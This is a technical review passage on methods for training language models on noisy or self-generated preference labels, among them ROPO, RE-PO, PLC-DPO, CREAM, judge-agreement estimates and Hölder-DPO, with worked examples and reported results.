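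The DPO part also makes the optimal margin finite. Without noise, the margin is 2.0 when the better response wins 60% of comparisons and 4.8 when it wins 90%. With 20% of labels flipped, the margin in the 90% case falls to 3.3 (derived). ROPO's loss therefore isn't fully immune to random noise, but it preserves some of the difference between weak and strong preferences. Liang and colleagues argue that these softer preferences could help a model avoid discriminating against minorities.

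ROPO then drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, flipped pairs made up about 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. For each dropped pair, the model writes new responses to the prompt. ROPO marks them all as worse than the original responses and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. It doesn't check whether a new response is better, so this step can create false negatives the same way SPIN does.

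The table separates these steps for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, using win rates against the older model text-davinci-003.

| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

In this table, the new loss adds 3.7 points at 40% flips and filtering adds only 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the loss alone lowers performance by 1.4 points, as one would expect if it ignores some useful pairs.

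### The probability that a mark is right

A symmetric loss reduces the weight of doubtful pairs without estimating how likely each mark is to be wrong. RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, calculates that probability. If the model's preference probability σ(m) is accurate and noise flips labels at rate ε, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a mark is right:

w = (1 − ε)σ(m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

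With ε = 0.2, w is 0.80 at a margin of 0, 0.99 at a margin of 3 and 0.17 at a margin of −3 (derived). For each batch, RE-PO

1. computes w for every pair from its current margin,
2. trains on w · ℓ(m) + (1 − w) · ℓ(−m), where ℓ is DPO's loss and w stays fixed during the update,
3. moves its estimate of ε a tenth of the way towards the batch average of 1 − w.

The initial value of ε is 0.1. If the data identify the annotators, RE-PO estimates a separate rate for each one. Otherwise it uses a single rate for the whole dataset, but w still varies from pair to pair. The method also works with other preference losses, including IPO.

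When ε is below one half, RE-PO still trains the model in the marked direction on a doubtful pair, but with a smaller weight. That weight is w − σ(m), which is always positive for such ε. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.30 for a margin of 0, 0.12 for a margin of −3 and 0.01 for a margin of −6. The model therefore learns the opposite order only if it does so from other pairs (all derived). The formula does not support the stronger claim by Cao and colleagues that, when w is close to zero, the second term flips the direction of training towards the true preference.

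For a fixed ε, this update also follows from the natural loss from which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derived cDPO. If ε is correct, the average optimum is the clean preference probability, so RE-PO can preserve the difference between weak and strong preferences, which the sigmoid loss discards. RE-PO does not treat ties separately.

RE-PO gave one pair a probability of only 0.037 of being labeled correctly, among the lowest it assigned. The prompt asked the model to classify a text about a film and write only the category number, which was 13. The chosen response gave the number, then added a series of invented problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The rejected response gave the number and a short explanation. The low probability seems reasonable.

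On responses sampled from the models themselves, without added flips, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The Mistral gain depends heavily on the settings. Changing the initial ε to 0.01, 0.25 or 0.45 lowered the win rate to between 30.9% and 31.4%, and changing how fast ε updates lowered it to between 30.1% and 33.4%. The main experiments used the settings that scored best on this same benchmark, so the 7-point gain is probably too optimistic.

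### Reversing some pairs and flattening others

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, can actually reverse a mark. It treats each pair as a mixture of three cases: the mark is right, the mark is reversed, or the pair is tied. It first standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. With z for the result, the three cases get the scores

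- right: z / 0.55
- reversed: −z / 0.55
- tied: −|z| / 1.15,

each plus a fixed starting value. PLC-DPO takes the exponential of each score and divides by their sum, which gives three weights q₁, q₂ and q₃ that add up to one. The corrected loss is

q₁ · [−log σ(m)] + q₂ · [−log σ(−m)] + q₃ · log(1 + e^|m|).

The last term is lowest at m = 0, so it pulls likely ties towards equal rewards. The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO. After that, the corrected loss gradually replaces up to 85% of DPO's loss on pairs where one of the three weights is clearly the largest.

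Because z measures the margin relative to the average, PLC-DPO can reverse a pair even when the model's ranking agrees with the label. Suppose margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a margin of 1. Then z is −1 and, with equal starting values, the weight for "reversed" is 91% (derived). In one test with 5% of labels flipped, "reversed" had the largest weight for 26% of all pairs. Cho and colleagues describe the weights as a guide for training rather than an audit of the labels.

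The table shows how three other methods did in the tests where rDPO scored poorly on randomly flipped labels. Win rates are again measured against a DPO model trained on the same labels, so a rising win rate can mean that DPO got worse.

| Dataset | Flipped | ROPO | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k | 0% | 25.9% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| Nectar-60k | 20% | 56.5% | 49.4% | 56.5% |
| Nectar-60k | 30% | 69.3% | 55.1% | 72.3% |
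| ORPO-mix-40k | 0% | 50.3% | 49.2% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 20% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 30% | 68.7% | 49.8% | 69.5% |

ROPO and PLC-DPO both did much better than DPO at high flip rates, while RE-PO gained little. ROPO was far worse than DPO on the original Nectar labels, which are fairly clean, and averaged only 39.0% on HH-Golden, where few pairs are probably reversed. These results fit the concern that a loss wastes good labels when it discounts pairs the model gets wrong, though ROPO's filtering may also have contributed. ROPO did not have this problem on ORPO-mix-40k.

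PLC-DPO avoided large drops in performance on the cleaner datasets. Its highest average, 74.3%, was on one of them, HH-Golden, so correcting wrong labels can't explain all of its advantage. Its win rate also depended on the judge: on the Vicuna prompts, it was 76.9% with the reward model used in most of these tests, but 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses.

To test the effect of ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and marked one of the two as preferred at random. At 30%, the average win rate against DPO was 68.5% for PLC-DPO and 51.6% for RE-PO. Without added ties, PLC-DPO's was 58.3%. However, PLC-DPO mostly failed to identify the ties. A version trained on the original data gave "tied" an average weight of 0.094 on these pairs and 0.084 on the others. It also gave "reversed" a higher weight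 on the ties, 0.194 compared with 0.127.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the reversed loss, which partly cancels the effect of an arbitrary label. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the "reversed" case lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the "tied" case lowered it only to 57.6%. Removing both the initial DPO phase and the confidence requirement lowered it to 48.9%, slightly below DPO itself.

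### Asking the model twice

Comparing two judgements is another way to look for doubtful marks in self-rewarding. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that different reward models often disagree about responses of similar quality. Self-rewarding has no outside reward models available, so CREAM uses the previous round's model as a second judge.

The model writes several responses to each prompt. CREAM ranks them by how much log-probability each has gained over the reference model, which serves as an implicit reward. Wang and colleagues chose this over written grading instructions because they consider models of around 7 billion parameters too weak to follow such instructions reliably. CREAM then ranks the same responses with the previous version and measures how consistent the two rankings are. With C for this consistency rate, the preference loss is

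C · ℓ(m) + (1 − C) · ℓ(−m).

Suppose the current model ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the previous one ranks them A, C, B, D. They agree on five of the six pairs. Using that share as the consistency rate gives cDPO with ε = 1/6, and the loss is lowest at a margin of log 5, or 1.61 (derived). CREAM therefore softens the labels according to measured disagreement instead of a noise rate chosen in advance.

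Agreement between two judges is good evidence that a label is right only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels they agree on are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every pair, but only 80% of the labels are right (derived). Two successive versions of one model probably share many errors, and they become more alike as training slows down, so rising consistency could mean that the second judge adds less information. ScPO's vote weighting has a similar weakness, since a model can repeat the same mistake across samples.

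*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares a model's verdict as a judge with the same model's implicit reward, and keeps only pairs on which the two agree. These two judgements may share fewer errors than successive versions of one ranking, although both still depend on what one model has learned. Filtering would also discard 32% of pairs if the two judgements were independent and each right 80% of the time (derived).

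### When the same model made the marks

The model whose margins or rankings are used to identify doubtful labels may also have assigned those labels. A human annotator's mistakes are usually unrelated to the model's, so a large negative margin can reveal them. But if the model labeled the pair, the same misconception can produce both the wrong label and a margin that supports it.

CREAM marks the response with the higher implicit reward as chosen, so no new pair can have a negative margin relative to the same reference model. With ε = 0.2, RE-PO's formula would then give every mark at least an 80% chance of being right. If the next round uses the current model as its reference, every margin starts at zero and the formula gives every mark exactly an 80% chance (derived).

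Voting can lead to a worse result. In the earlier two-answer question, which the model gets right 40% of the time, 77% of the pairs were reversed. Suppose training follows this majority until the wrong answer has a margin of 3 over the right one. RE-PO's formula then gives the reversed marks a 99% chance of being right and the correct marks 17% (derived). RE-PO would therefore give little weight to the correctly marked pairs, which could have corrected the model.

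Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds the true reliability of the labels when the model's preference probabilities are already accurate. They start from instruction-tuned models that judge reasonably well, and acknowledge that RE-PO might fail with a badly misaligned starting model because it could become confident in wrong labels. Nishimori and colleagues note that annotators probably make more mistakes when the two responses are similar, which their theory doesn't cover.

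Cho and colleagues tested the problem most directly, by flipping 20% of the labels at random. PLC-DPO's weight for "reversed" averaged 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. The AUROC was 0.73, meaning that a random flipped pair had a higher weight than a random unflipped one 73% of the time. Extending the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC, so early mistakes don't seem to have become permanent. On unflipped data, the weights also predicted where a separate reward model's rankings differed from the labels (AUROC 0.78). The paper used the same reward model to compute most of its win rates, so the two kinds of evidence aren't independent.

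In all of these checks, the labels came from outside the model in training, and the added flips did not depend on the model's own rankings. The results were much worse when Cho and colleagues flipped labels on hard pairs. With 5% flipped, the weight for "reversed" averaged 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the others, and the AUROC was 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even with 30% flipped, the AUROC was only 0.59. A likely explanation is that the model already ranked many hard pairs wrongly, so the flipped labels matched its rankings. Labels produced by a model's own mistakes match its rankings in the same way.

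## Estimating the noise rate without labels

The noise-robust losses take ε as an input or estimate it during training, and the PU correction needs τ. Counting the errors would require true labels, which self-generated pairs don't have. Several methods estimate one of the two rates from the recorded preferences, from agreement between judges, or from the trained model's confidence. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption, and some of these assumptions are hard to defend when a model labels its own pairs.

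### What the recorded preferences can reveal

A response with a reward lead of r wins a clean comparison with probability σ(r). With random noise at rate ε, it wins a recorded one with probability

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(r).

This is one equation with two unknowns. If the better response wins 74% of recorded comparisons, all of these explanations fit equally well (derived):

| Flip rate ε | Clean win probability | Reward lead |
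|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.26 | 100% | infinite |

The data rule out only flip rates above 0.26, because no response can win more than 100% of clean comparisons. In general, ε can be at most 1 − q for the pair with the highest q, and it equals that limit only if one response in that pair would win every clean comparison. RE-PO, which updates ε as it trains, has the same ambiguity. At the start of training all margins are zero, so its formula returns the initial ε (derived).

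Comparing three responses to one prompt gives more information, because in the Bradley–Terry model reward differences add up. Suppose A beats B in 74% of recorded comparisons, and B beats C in 74%. Without noise, A should beat C 89% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.2, it should do so only 79% of the time. Write ½ + u for the win rate in the two close comparisons and ½ + v for A's win rate over C. Then

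(½ − ε)² = u²v / (2u − v) (derived).

With u = 0.24 and v = 0.293, this gives ε = 0.2. But the result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that all three pairs have the same flip rate. Suppose A is always better than B, and B always better than C, and a judge errs on 26% of the close comparisons (A against B and B against C) and 11% of the easier one (A against C). The formula then gives ε = 0, because it counts every error as a sign of weak preference (derived). A model asked the same question again may also repeat its mistake, so the comparisons would not be independent.

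### Tuning ε on held-out pairs

One can also treat ε as a setting and keep the value whose model does best on held-out pairs, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did with Anthropic's dialogues. Suppose the held-out labels contain random noise too, and let A be the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly according to the clean labels. Its measured accuracy is

ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

With 20% of labels flipped, models with a true accuracy of 70% and 75% score 62% and 65%. The better model still scores higher, so noisy pairs are good enough for choosing between models. But a score of 65% could also come from a true accuracy of 65% with no noise, or 87.5% with 30% noise (derived).

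The best-scoring setting doesn't reveal ε either. With unlimited data, rDPO ranks the better response first at any setting below one half, so all of these settings should reach the same accuracy. In practice, their scores differ because data and training time are limited, and the best setting may be far from the true noise rate.

Choosing the noise rate by held-out loss is worse. DPO's loss on noisy pairs is lowest when σ(m) matches the recorded win rate, which favours a noise rate of zero however noisy the data are. rDPO's own loss subtracts the margin times a factor that grows with the chosen noise rate, so the largest value tried gives the lowest loss as long as the average margin is positive (both derived).

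### Extreme probabilities and anchor points

The upper limit on ε becomes an estimate if the winner is certain for some pairs, called anchor points. One trains a classifier to predict the recorded preference, finds the pairs on which it is most confident, and subtracts that confidence from 1. If the highest predicted probability is 80%, the estimate of ε is 20%.

If there are no anchor points, the estimated noise rate is too high, which is the dangerous direction of error for rDPO. For example, if the true flip rate is 20% and the better response in a pair wins 95% of clean comparisons, its recorded win rate is 77%, so the estimate would be 23%.

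Chance can instead make the estimate too low. If 1,000 pairs each have a certain winner and 100 recorded comparisons, and 20% of the results are flipped, the highest win rate among them would typically be about 92%, which puts ε at 8% (derived). A neural network that has memorised its training labels can be even more overconfident. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum reduces this problem but requires more of the pairs to be anchor points.

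Self-generated pairs pose a more basic problem because the marks may follow a rule. SPIN always marks the reference as chosen, and a judge may reliably prefer longer answers. A classifier can learn such a rule and predict the marks almost perfectly. The estimate of ε is then close to zero, even if the rule is often wrong.

Mixture-proportion estimation applies the same idea to τ. The pool follows p = τp⁺ + (1 − τ)p⁻, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions of good and bad responses. Samples from p and p⁺ don't determine τ, because some bad responses may look like good ones. However, p/p⁺ is at least τ for every type of response, so its lowest value is an upper limit on τ. That value equals τ if some type of response is always good.

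Suppose τ is 0.3, and 40% of good solutions check their answer by a second method. If 2% of bad solutions also do so, 13.4% of the pool contains such a check, and the ratio is 0.134/0.4, or 0.34. If 10% of bad solutions do so, the ratio rises to 0.48. The method therefore needs a feature that bad responses almost never have.

Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) argue in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* that it is not unrealistic to assume the class shares are known exactly, because they can be estimated with methods from Scott and colleagues (2013), Menon and colleagues (2015), and Liu and Tao (2016). That seems optimistic for a model's solutions to hard problems, because mixture-proportion estimation needs a representative sample of good solutions, and voting gives only a guess at which ones are good.

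### Agreement between judges

The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates annotators' error rates from the labels they give to the same items. In its simplest version, which *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) calls the one-coin model, each annotator has a single accuracy and makes mistakes independently of the others.

Let c be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Working out that probability gives

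2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 70%, and judges 2 and 3 on 65%. Then

c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.40, c₂c₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is 0.6 and c₃ is 0.5. The judges' accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 75%, and if judge 1 marked the preference pairs, ε is 10% (all derived).

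Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement, so we also have to assume that the judges are better than chance. The estimate also needs a fair amount of data, since the standard error for judge 1 is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and about 6 with 100 (derived).

Ties distort the estimate. If 30% of the pairs are tied and each judge picks a winner at random on those, the method estimates judge 1's error at 16.5%, although judge 1 reverses only 10% of the clear pairs, or 7% of all pairs (derived).

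Shared mistakes do more harm. If the same three judges behave as before on 80% of the pairs but all give the same wrong verdict on the remaining 20%, their pairwise agreement rates become 79.2%, 76% and 72%.

| Judge | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 28% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 36% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 40% |

Every judge's estimated accuracy has risen even though the judges have become much less accurate, because the method counts their extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. This error can't be detected from the data, since three equations with three unknowns fit exactly. All figures in the table are derived.

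A fourth judge makes it possible to check whether the judges' mistakes are independent. If they are, the products c₁c₂ · c₃c₄, c₁c₃ · c₂c₄ and c₁c₄ · c₂c₃ must be equal. If the fourth judge is right on 70% of the ordinary pairs and shares the same wrong verdicts, the products are 0.210, 0.204 and 0.201. A few thousand pairs would not be enough to distinguish such small differences from chance (derived).

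Language models are likely to share mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point to overlapping training text, similar preference training and common stylistic habits as reasons. They call it "correlation collapse" when a panel agrees because of a shared bias. They tested panels of 5 to 17 model judges on five benchmarks with known answers or human preferences, and ranked the verdicts by how risky they looked, using either a Dawid–Skene model or their own method, SCUR. SCUR combines the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and how much the verdicts change when the answer order or grading instructions change.

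| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | Wrong in safest half, Dawid–Skene | Wrong in safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

MMLU consists of exam questions with definite answers. If 17 equally accurate judges made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong on 23% of items only if each judge were right about 59% of the time (derived). Shared mistakes are a more plausible explanation. On Chatbot Arena, "wrong" means disagreeing with a human vote, so differences in taste probably account for part of the 34%.

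SCUR found safer verdicts than the Dawid–Skene model on every benchmark. It ranks verdicts by risk, which can help decide which pairs a person should check first, but it doesn't estimate the error rate ε.

For self-generated pairs, the available judges are often versions of one model, or one model with different prompts. Such judges probably share even more mistakes than the panels in the table, which would make the Dawid–Skene estimate of ε too low.

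### Swapping the order of the responses

A judge that changes its verdict when the two responses swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders, provided one response is truly better. If d is the share of such pairs on which the verdict changes, then

mean error over both orders = d/2 + share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders.

Half the rate at which verdicts change in the swap test is therefore a lower bound on the judge's mean error (derived). If 20% of verdicts change, the judge is wrong at least 10% of the time. If it gets another 12% of pairs wrong in both orders, its error is 22%, but the bound is still 10%.

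Unlike Dawid–Skene, this bound doesn't assume independent mistakes or a judge that beats chance. A judge that always picks the first response changes its verdict on every pair, and the bound correctly gives an error of 50%. But the bound only covers pairs where one response is better, because a changed verdict on a tied pair isn't a mistake. If 40% of the pairs are tied and the judge picks at random on those, it changes its verdict on 20% of all pairs without making any errors (derived).

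Discarding the pairs whose verdicts changed is sensible, but the bound gives no information about errors in the remaining pairs, which may include every pair that the judge gets wrong in both orders.

Order swapping doesn't apply to a majority vote, but one can draw a second set of samples and check whether the majority changes. Half the disagreement rate is a lower bound on the error rate. For the two-answer question with eight samples per vote, excluding ties, a model that is right on 70% of its samples produces votes that disagree 12.5% of the time. The bound is 6.3%, close to the true error of 6.7%. If the model is right on only 40% of its samples, the votes disagree 35% of the time, so the bound is 17.5%, while the true error is 77% (derived). Repeating the vote reveals chance errors well but mostly misses a stable wrong majority.

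### Hölder-DPO's closed-form estimate

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate the noise rate from the trained model's margins. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces DPO's loss with

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ controls how strongly the loss discounts doubtful pairs and is 2 by default. As a pair's margin becomes very negative, its influence on training falls to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property.

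At γ = 2, the update weight is 6σ(m)²σ(−m)², which is 0.375 at a margin of 0 and 0.012 at −3, where DPO's weight is 0.95. The losses on a pair and its swapped version sum to −1 at every margin, so the default version is a symmetric loss, like those in SymPO (all derived).

After training, let pᵢ be σ(m) for pair i, and let p̄ be the average over all pairs. The estimated share of flipped pairs is

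ε̂ = max{0, 1 − p̄ · Σpᵢ^γ / Σpᵢ^(1+γ)}.

The paper prints a minimum instead of a maximum, apparently by mistake, since a minimum would always give zero. The method then flags that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest pᵢ.

If a model gives eight pairs a probability of 1 and two flipped pairs a probability of 0, the average p̄ is 0.8, the ratio of the sums is 1, and ε̂ is correctly 0.2. Fujisawa and colleagues added the factor p̄ to the original theoretical formula because, without it, the sample version could never give a positive share of flipped pairs.

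The theory assumes "tail contamination", which means that a well-trained model gives flipped pairs a probability close to zero. This is reasonable for a pair whose better response wins 99% of clean comparisons. But if the better response wins only 60%, a model with the correct preferences still gives the flipped label a probability of 0.4.

The formula also doesn't distinguish noise from ordinary variation in confidence. Suppose every label is correct, and the model gives half the pairs a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.5. The formula then estimates that 15% of the labels are wrong. If the model instead gives every pair the same probability, including reversed pairs whose wrong labels it has learned, the estimate is zero. Both estimates are derived.

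In the first test, Fujisawa and colleagues reused the film-review setup from *Provably Robust DPO*, flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. The estimates were accurate up to 20%, then levelled off. With 40% flipped, they depended heavily on γ:

| γ | Estimated share flipped | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs found (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
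| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

Setting γ to 6 gives nearly the right noise rate, but we only know this because the experimenters set the flip rate. The default value is more useful for finding wrong labels than for counting them, since 93% of the pairs it flagged were flipped.

On HH-Golden, detection was nearly perfect with two different models. GPT-4 wrote the improved responses in that dataset, and its style may make flipped pairs easy to spot. Both responses in a self-generated pair come from the same model, so this clue is absent.

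For the original Anthropic dialogues, without added flips, the estimated noise rate was about 25%. This is at the low end of the roughly 25% to 30% that Im and Li cite, but well above Wu's 10% to 15%, and the true rate is unknown. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rates of all the methods tested, and DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This shows that removing the flagged pairs helped, but not that all of them had reversed labels. In many flagged examples, the prompt asked for something harmful and both responses gave information instead of refusing, so some of these pairs may be better described as ties between two bad responses.

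### Learning from two unlabeled pools

Unlabeled-unlabeled learning needs no samples known to be good. It starts from two pools that contain different shares of good samples and uses the difference between them. Write p_A and p_B for the distributions of the pools and θ_A and θ_B for their shares of good samples, with θ_A larger. Each pool is a mixture of good and bad samples, so solving the two mixture equations gives

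p⁺ = [(1 − θ_B)p_A − (1 − θ_A)p_B] / (θ_A − θ_B),

p⁻ = [θ_A p_B − θ_B p_A] / (θ_A − θ_B).

If every sample in the first pool is good, the second formula is the one from PU learning, with τ = θ_B.

Asano and colleagues use a language model to sort texts into a "positive" and a "negative" pool. They train a classifier on the two pools with this correction, use it to sort all the texts again, and repeat this five times. As in PU learning, a flexible classifier can push the corrected loss below zero, so they turn negative loss estimates into small penalties.

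The method could also apply to preference pairs. In the earlier example of a judge with 80% accuracy, 90% of the solutions that passed were right, as were 37% of those that failed. Let L(pass, fail) be DPO's average loss when the chosen response passed and the rejected one failed, and so on for the other combinations. The average loss for a right solution paired with a wrong one is then

1.99 · L(pass, fail) − 0.81 · L(pass, pass) − 0.31 · L(fail, fail) + 0.12 · L(fail, pass) (derived).

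This corrects for tied and reversed pairs together, without any known good responses. It assumes that the judge's chance of passing a solution depends only on whether the solution is right. A judge that passes the most convincing mistakes would break this assumption. Asano and colleagues tested only classification and left training language models to future work.

The correction also needs the two shares. Asano and colleagues tested the method both with the true shares and with shares estimated from 50 labelled examples. With the judge above, 50 labels would give standard errors of about 5 percentage points for the solutions that pass and 11 for those that fail. If the estimate for the solutions that fail is one standard error too low, about 15% of the corrected "wrong" solutions are still right (derived).

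Even so, 50 labels were enough for good results in these experiments. On three easier tasks, which included detecting fake news and unsafe answers, the classifier eventually did about as well as it did when given the true shares. On two of three harder tasks, it started out worse, but the gap narrowed over the rounds. It also outperformed repeated self-correction by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were strong models in early 2025.

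The method needs the two pools to have different shares of good samples. If the shares are equal, the denominator θ_A − θ_B is zero and the pools provide no training signal. When the language model's initial labels for the fake-news task were only about 60% accurate, the classifier improved little, although it did improve on a protein task from a starting accuracy of about 55%.

### What a few true labels add

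A small random sample of true labels is enough to estimate the noise rate directly. If the error rate is 28%, checking 100 pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. In the example with shared mistakes, this would rule out the 8.5% estimate from judge agreement (derived).

The sample has to represent the whole dataset, including the hard problems. In the earlier mixture of two-answer questions, a vote reversed about 7% of the pairs on easier questions and 14% overall. Checking only the easier questions would underestimate the noise rate by half.

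A few labels can also make a large number of unchecked verdicts useful. If a judge passes a share a of right solutions and a share b of wrong ones, the overall pass rate is aτ + b(1 − τ), so

τ = (pass rate − b) / (a − b).

With a pass rate of 62%, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, τ is 0.7. If we mistakenly set b to 0.3, the estimate of τ falls to 0.64 (derived). In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate τ, a and b together, using a small human-labelled set and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. They restrict a and b to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which introduces some bias but reduces random error. They report a mean squared error up to 9% lower than that of simpler methods. When they estimated the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence, the error was up to 30% lower than that of the strongest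 alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

Labels can also show how far to trust each judge. Li gives each judge a weight of log[(c + 1)/(w + 1)], where c and w are its numbers of correct and wrong verdicts on labelled pairs. A judge that is right on 70 of 100 pairs gets a weight of 0.83, while one that is right on 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts just as much in the opposite direction. We couldn't tell these two judges apart without labels.

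The weights still assume independent mistakes, but Li then adjusts the combined scores to match how often they are right on the labelled pairs. In the example with shared mistakes, the three judges' true accuracies are 72%, 64% and 60%. When all three agree, the weights alone give an 87% chance that they are right, but the true figure is 68%. Comparing the scores with true labels would reveal the difference (derived).

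Li's experiments used half of each benchmark for this adjustment. On all four benchmarks, keeping all the judges then gave a lower average log loss than keeping only the five most accurate. On JudgeBench, for example, the losses were 0.016 and 0.019. Both are surprisingly low for a benchmark that is hard for many judges, since a loss of 0.016 corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the right answer (derived). The size of the advantage therefore needs independent confirmation.

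*DeDPO* uses true labels in the training loss and doesn't need ε. For each labelled pair, its correction is the human-label loss minus the AI-label loss, which is zero if the AI marked the pair correctly and the margin m in the direction of the AI's mark if it didn't. The full loss is therefore DPO's average loss on the AI's marks, plus the sum of the margins on the wrongly marked labelled pairs divided by the total number of labelled pairs (derived).

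This has the same weakness as rDPO. With 100 labelled pairs among 10,000, each labelled error counts 100 times as much as an ordinary pair. A model can memorise those few pairs and lower the loss without limit by making their margins more and more negative, while learning nothing about the other 9,900 (derived).

*DeDPO* allows the AI labels to come from the margins of the model being trained, which makes it one of the few corrections designed with self-labelling in mind. But the proof that it learns quickly even from poor AI labels requires the labelling model to have been trained on separate data, and a model that labels its own training pairs doesn't seem to meet that condition.

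## When the errors are not random

cDPO, rDPO and the symmetric losses all assume random noise, but a model's own mistakes are rarely random. A model tends to make the same mistake each time it tries a question, so the reversed pairs gather on particular prompts, where they can outnumber the correct ones.

### One noise rate for two kinds of question

In a training set built from the earlier two-answer questions, with eight votes on each, the model might get half the questions right on 70% of its tries and the other half on 40%. After ties and unanimous votes are removed, 7% of the remaining pairs are reversed on the easier questions and 77% on the harder ones (all figures in this example are derived). The combined rate is 41%, so rDPO's guarantee seems to apply if only the combined rate is compared with the limit of one half.

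Suppose we set ε to 0.41, the correct rate for the dataset as a whole, and the model can fit each kind of question separately. The table shows the margin of the right answer over the wrong one that minimizes each average loss.

| Loss | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.56 | −1.20 |
| cDPO | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | grows without limit | falls without limit |
| Sigmoid | grows without limit | falls without limit |

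On the harder questions, every loss trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. cDPO only weakens this preference, while rDPO's first update towards the wrong answer is 5.6 times as strong as DPO's.

Using ε = 0.77 for only the harder questions would fix rDPO, but we can't tell from the marks which questions those are. Suppose a model answers A on 60% of its tries and B on 40%. If A is right, 23% of the pairs are reversed, and if B is right, 77% are. The responses and marks look the same in both cases, so any loss that uses only the responses and marks produces the same model. Wang and colleagues made the same point about cases where the long-run majority answer is wrong.

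### Wrong majorities on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often majority voting makes answers worse. The test used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B each answered every question at least 64 times, and Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample majority. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

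Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The average therefore doesn't show the harm to most questions. Llama started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's result is more informative.

Strong agreement among samples was a poor sign of a right answer. On 59 questions, at least three quarters of Qwen's samples gave the same answer, but that answer was right on only 52.5% of them. Llama's samples agreed this strongly on 35 questions, and the majority answer was right on 28.6% of them, slightly lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. A strict vote threshold would therefore have let through many pairs with a wrong chosen response, although some of these would be ties between two wrong answers.

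Bahuguna also tested a rule that took the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise used all 64. It saved computation and kept accuracy within 0.2 points of always using 64. A similar rule based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, also barely changed accuracy. Entropy only weakly predicted which questions voting would harm, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama. One reason is that the average response had 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so average entropy mostly reflected the surrounding prose.

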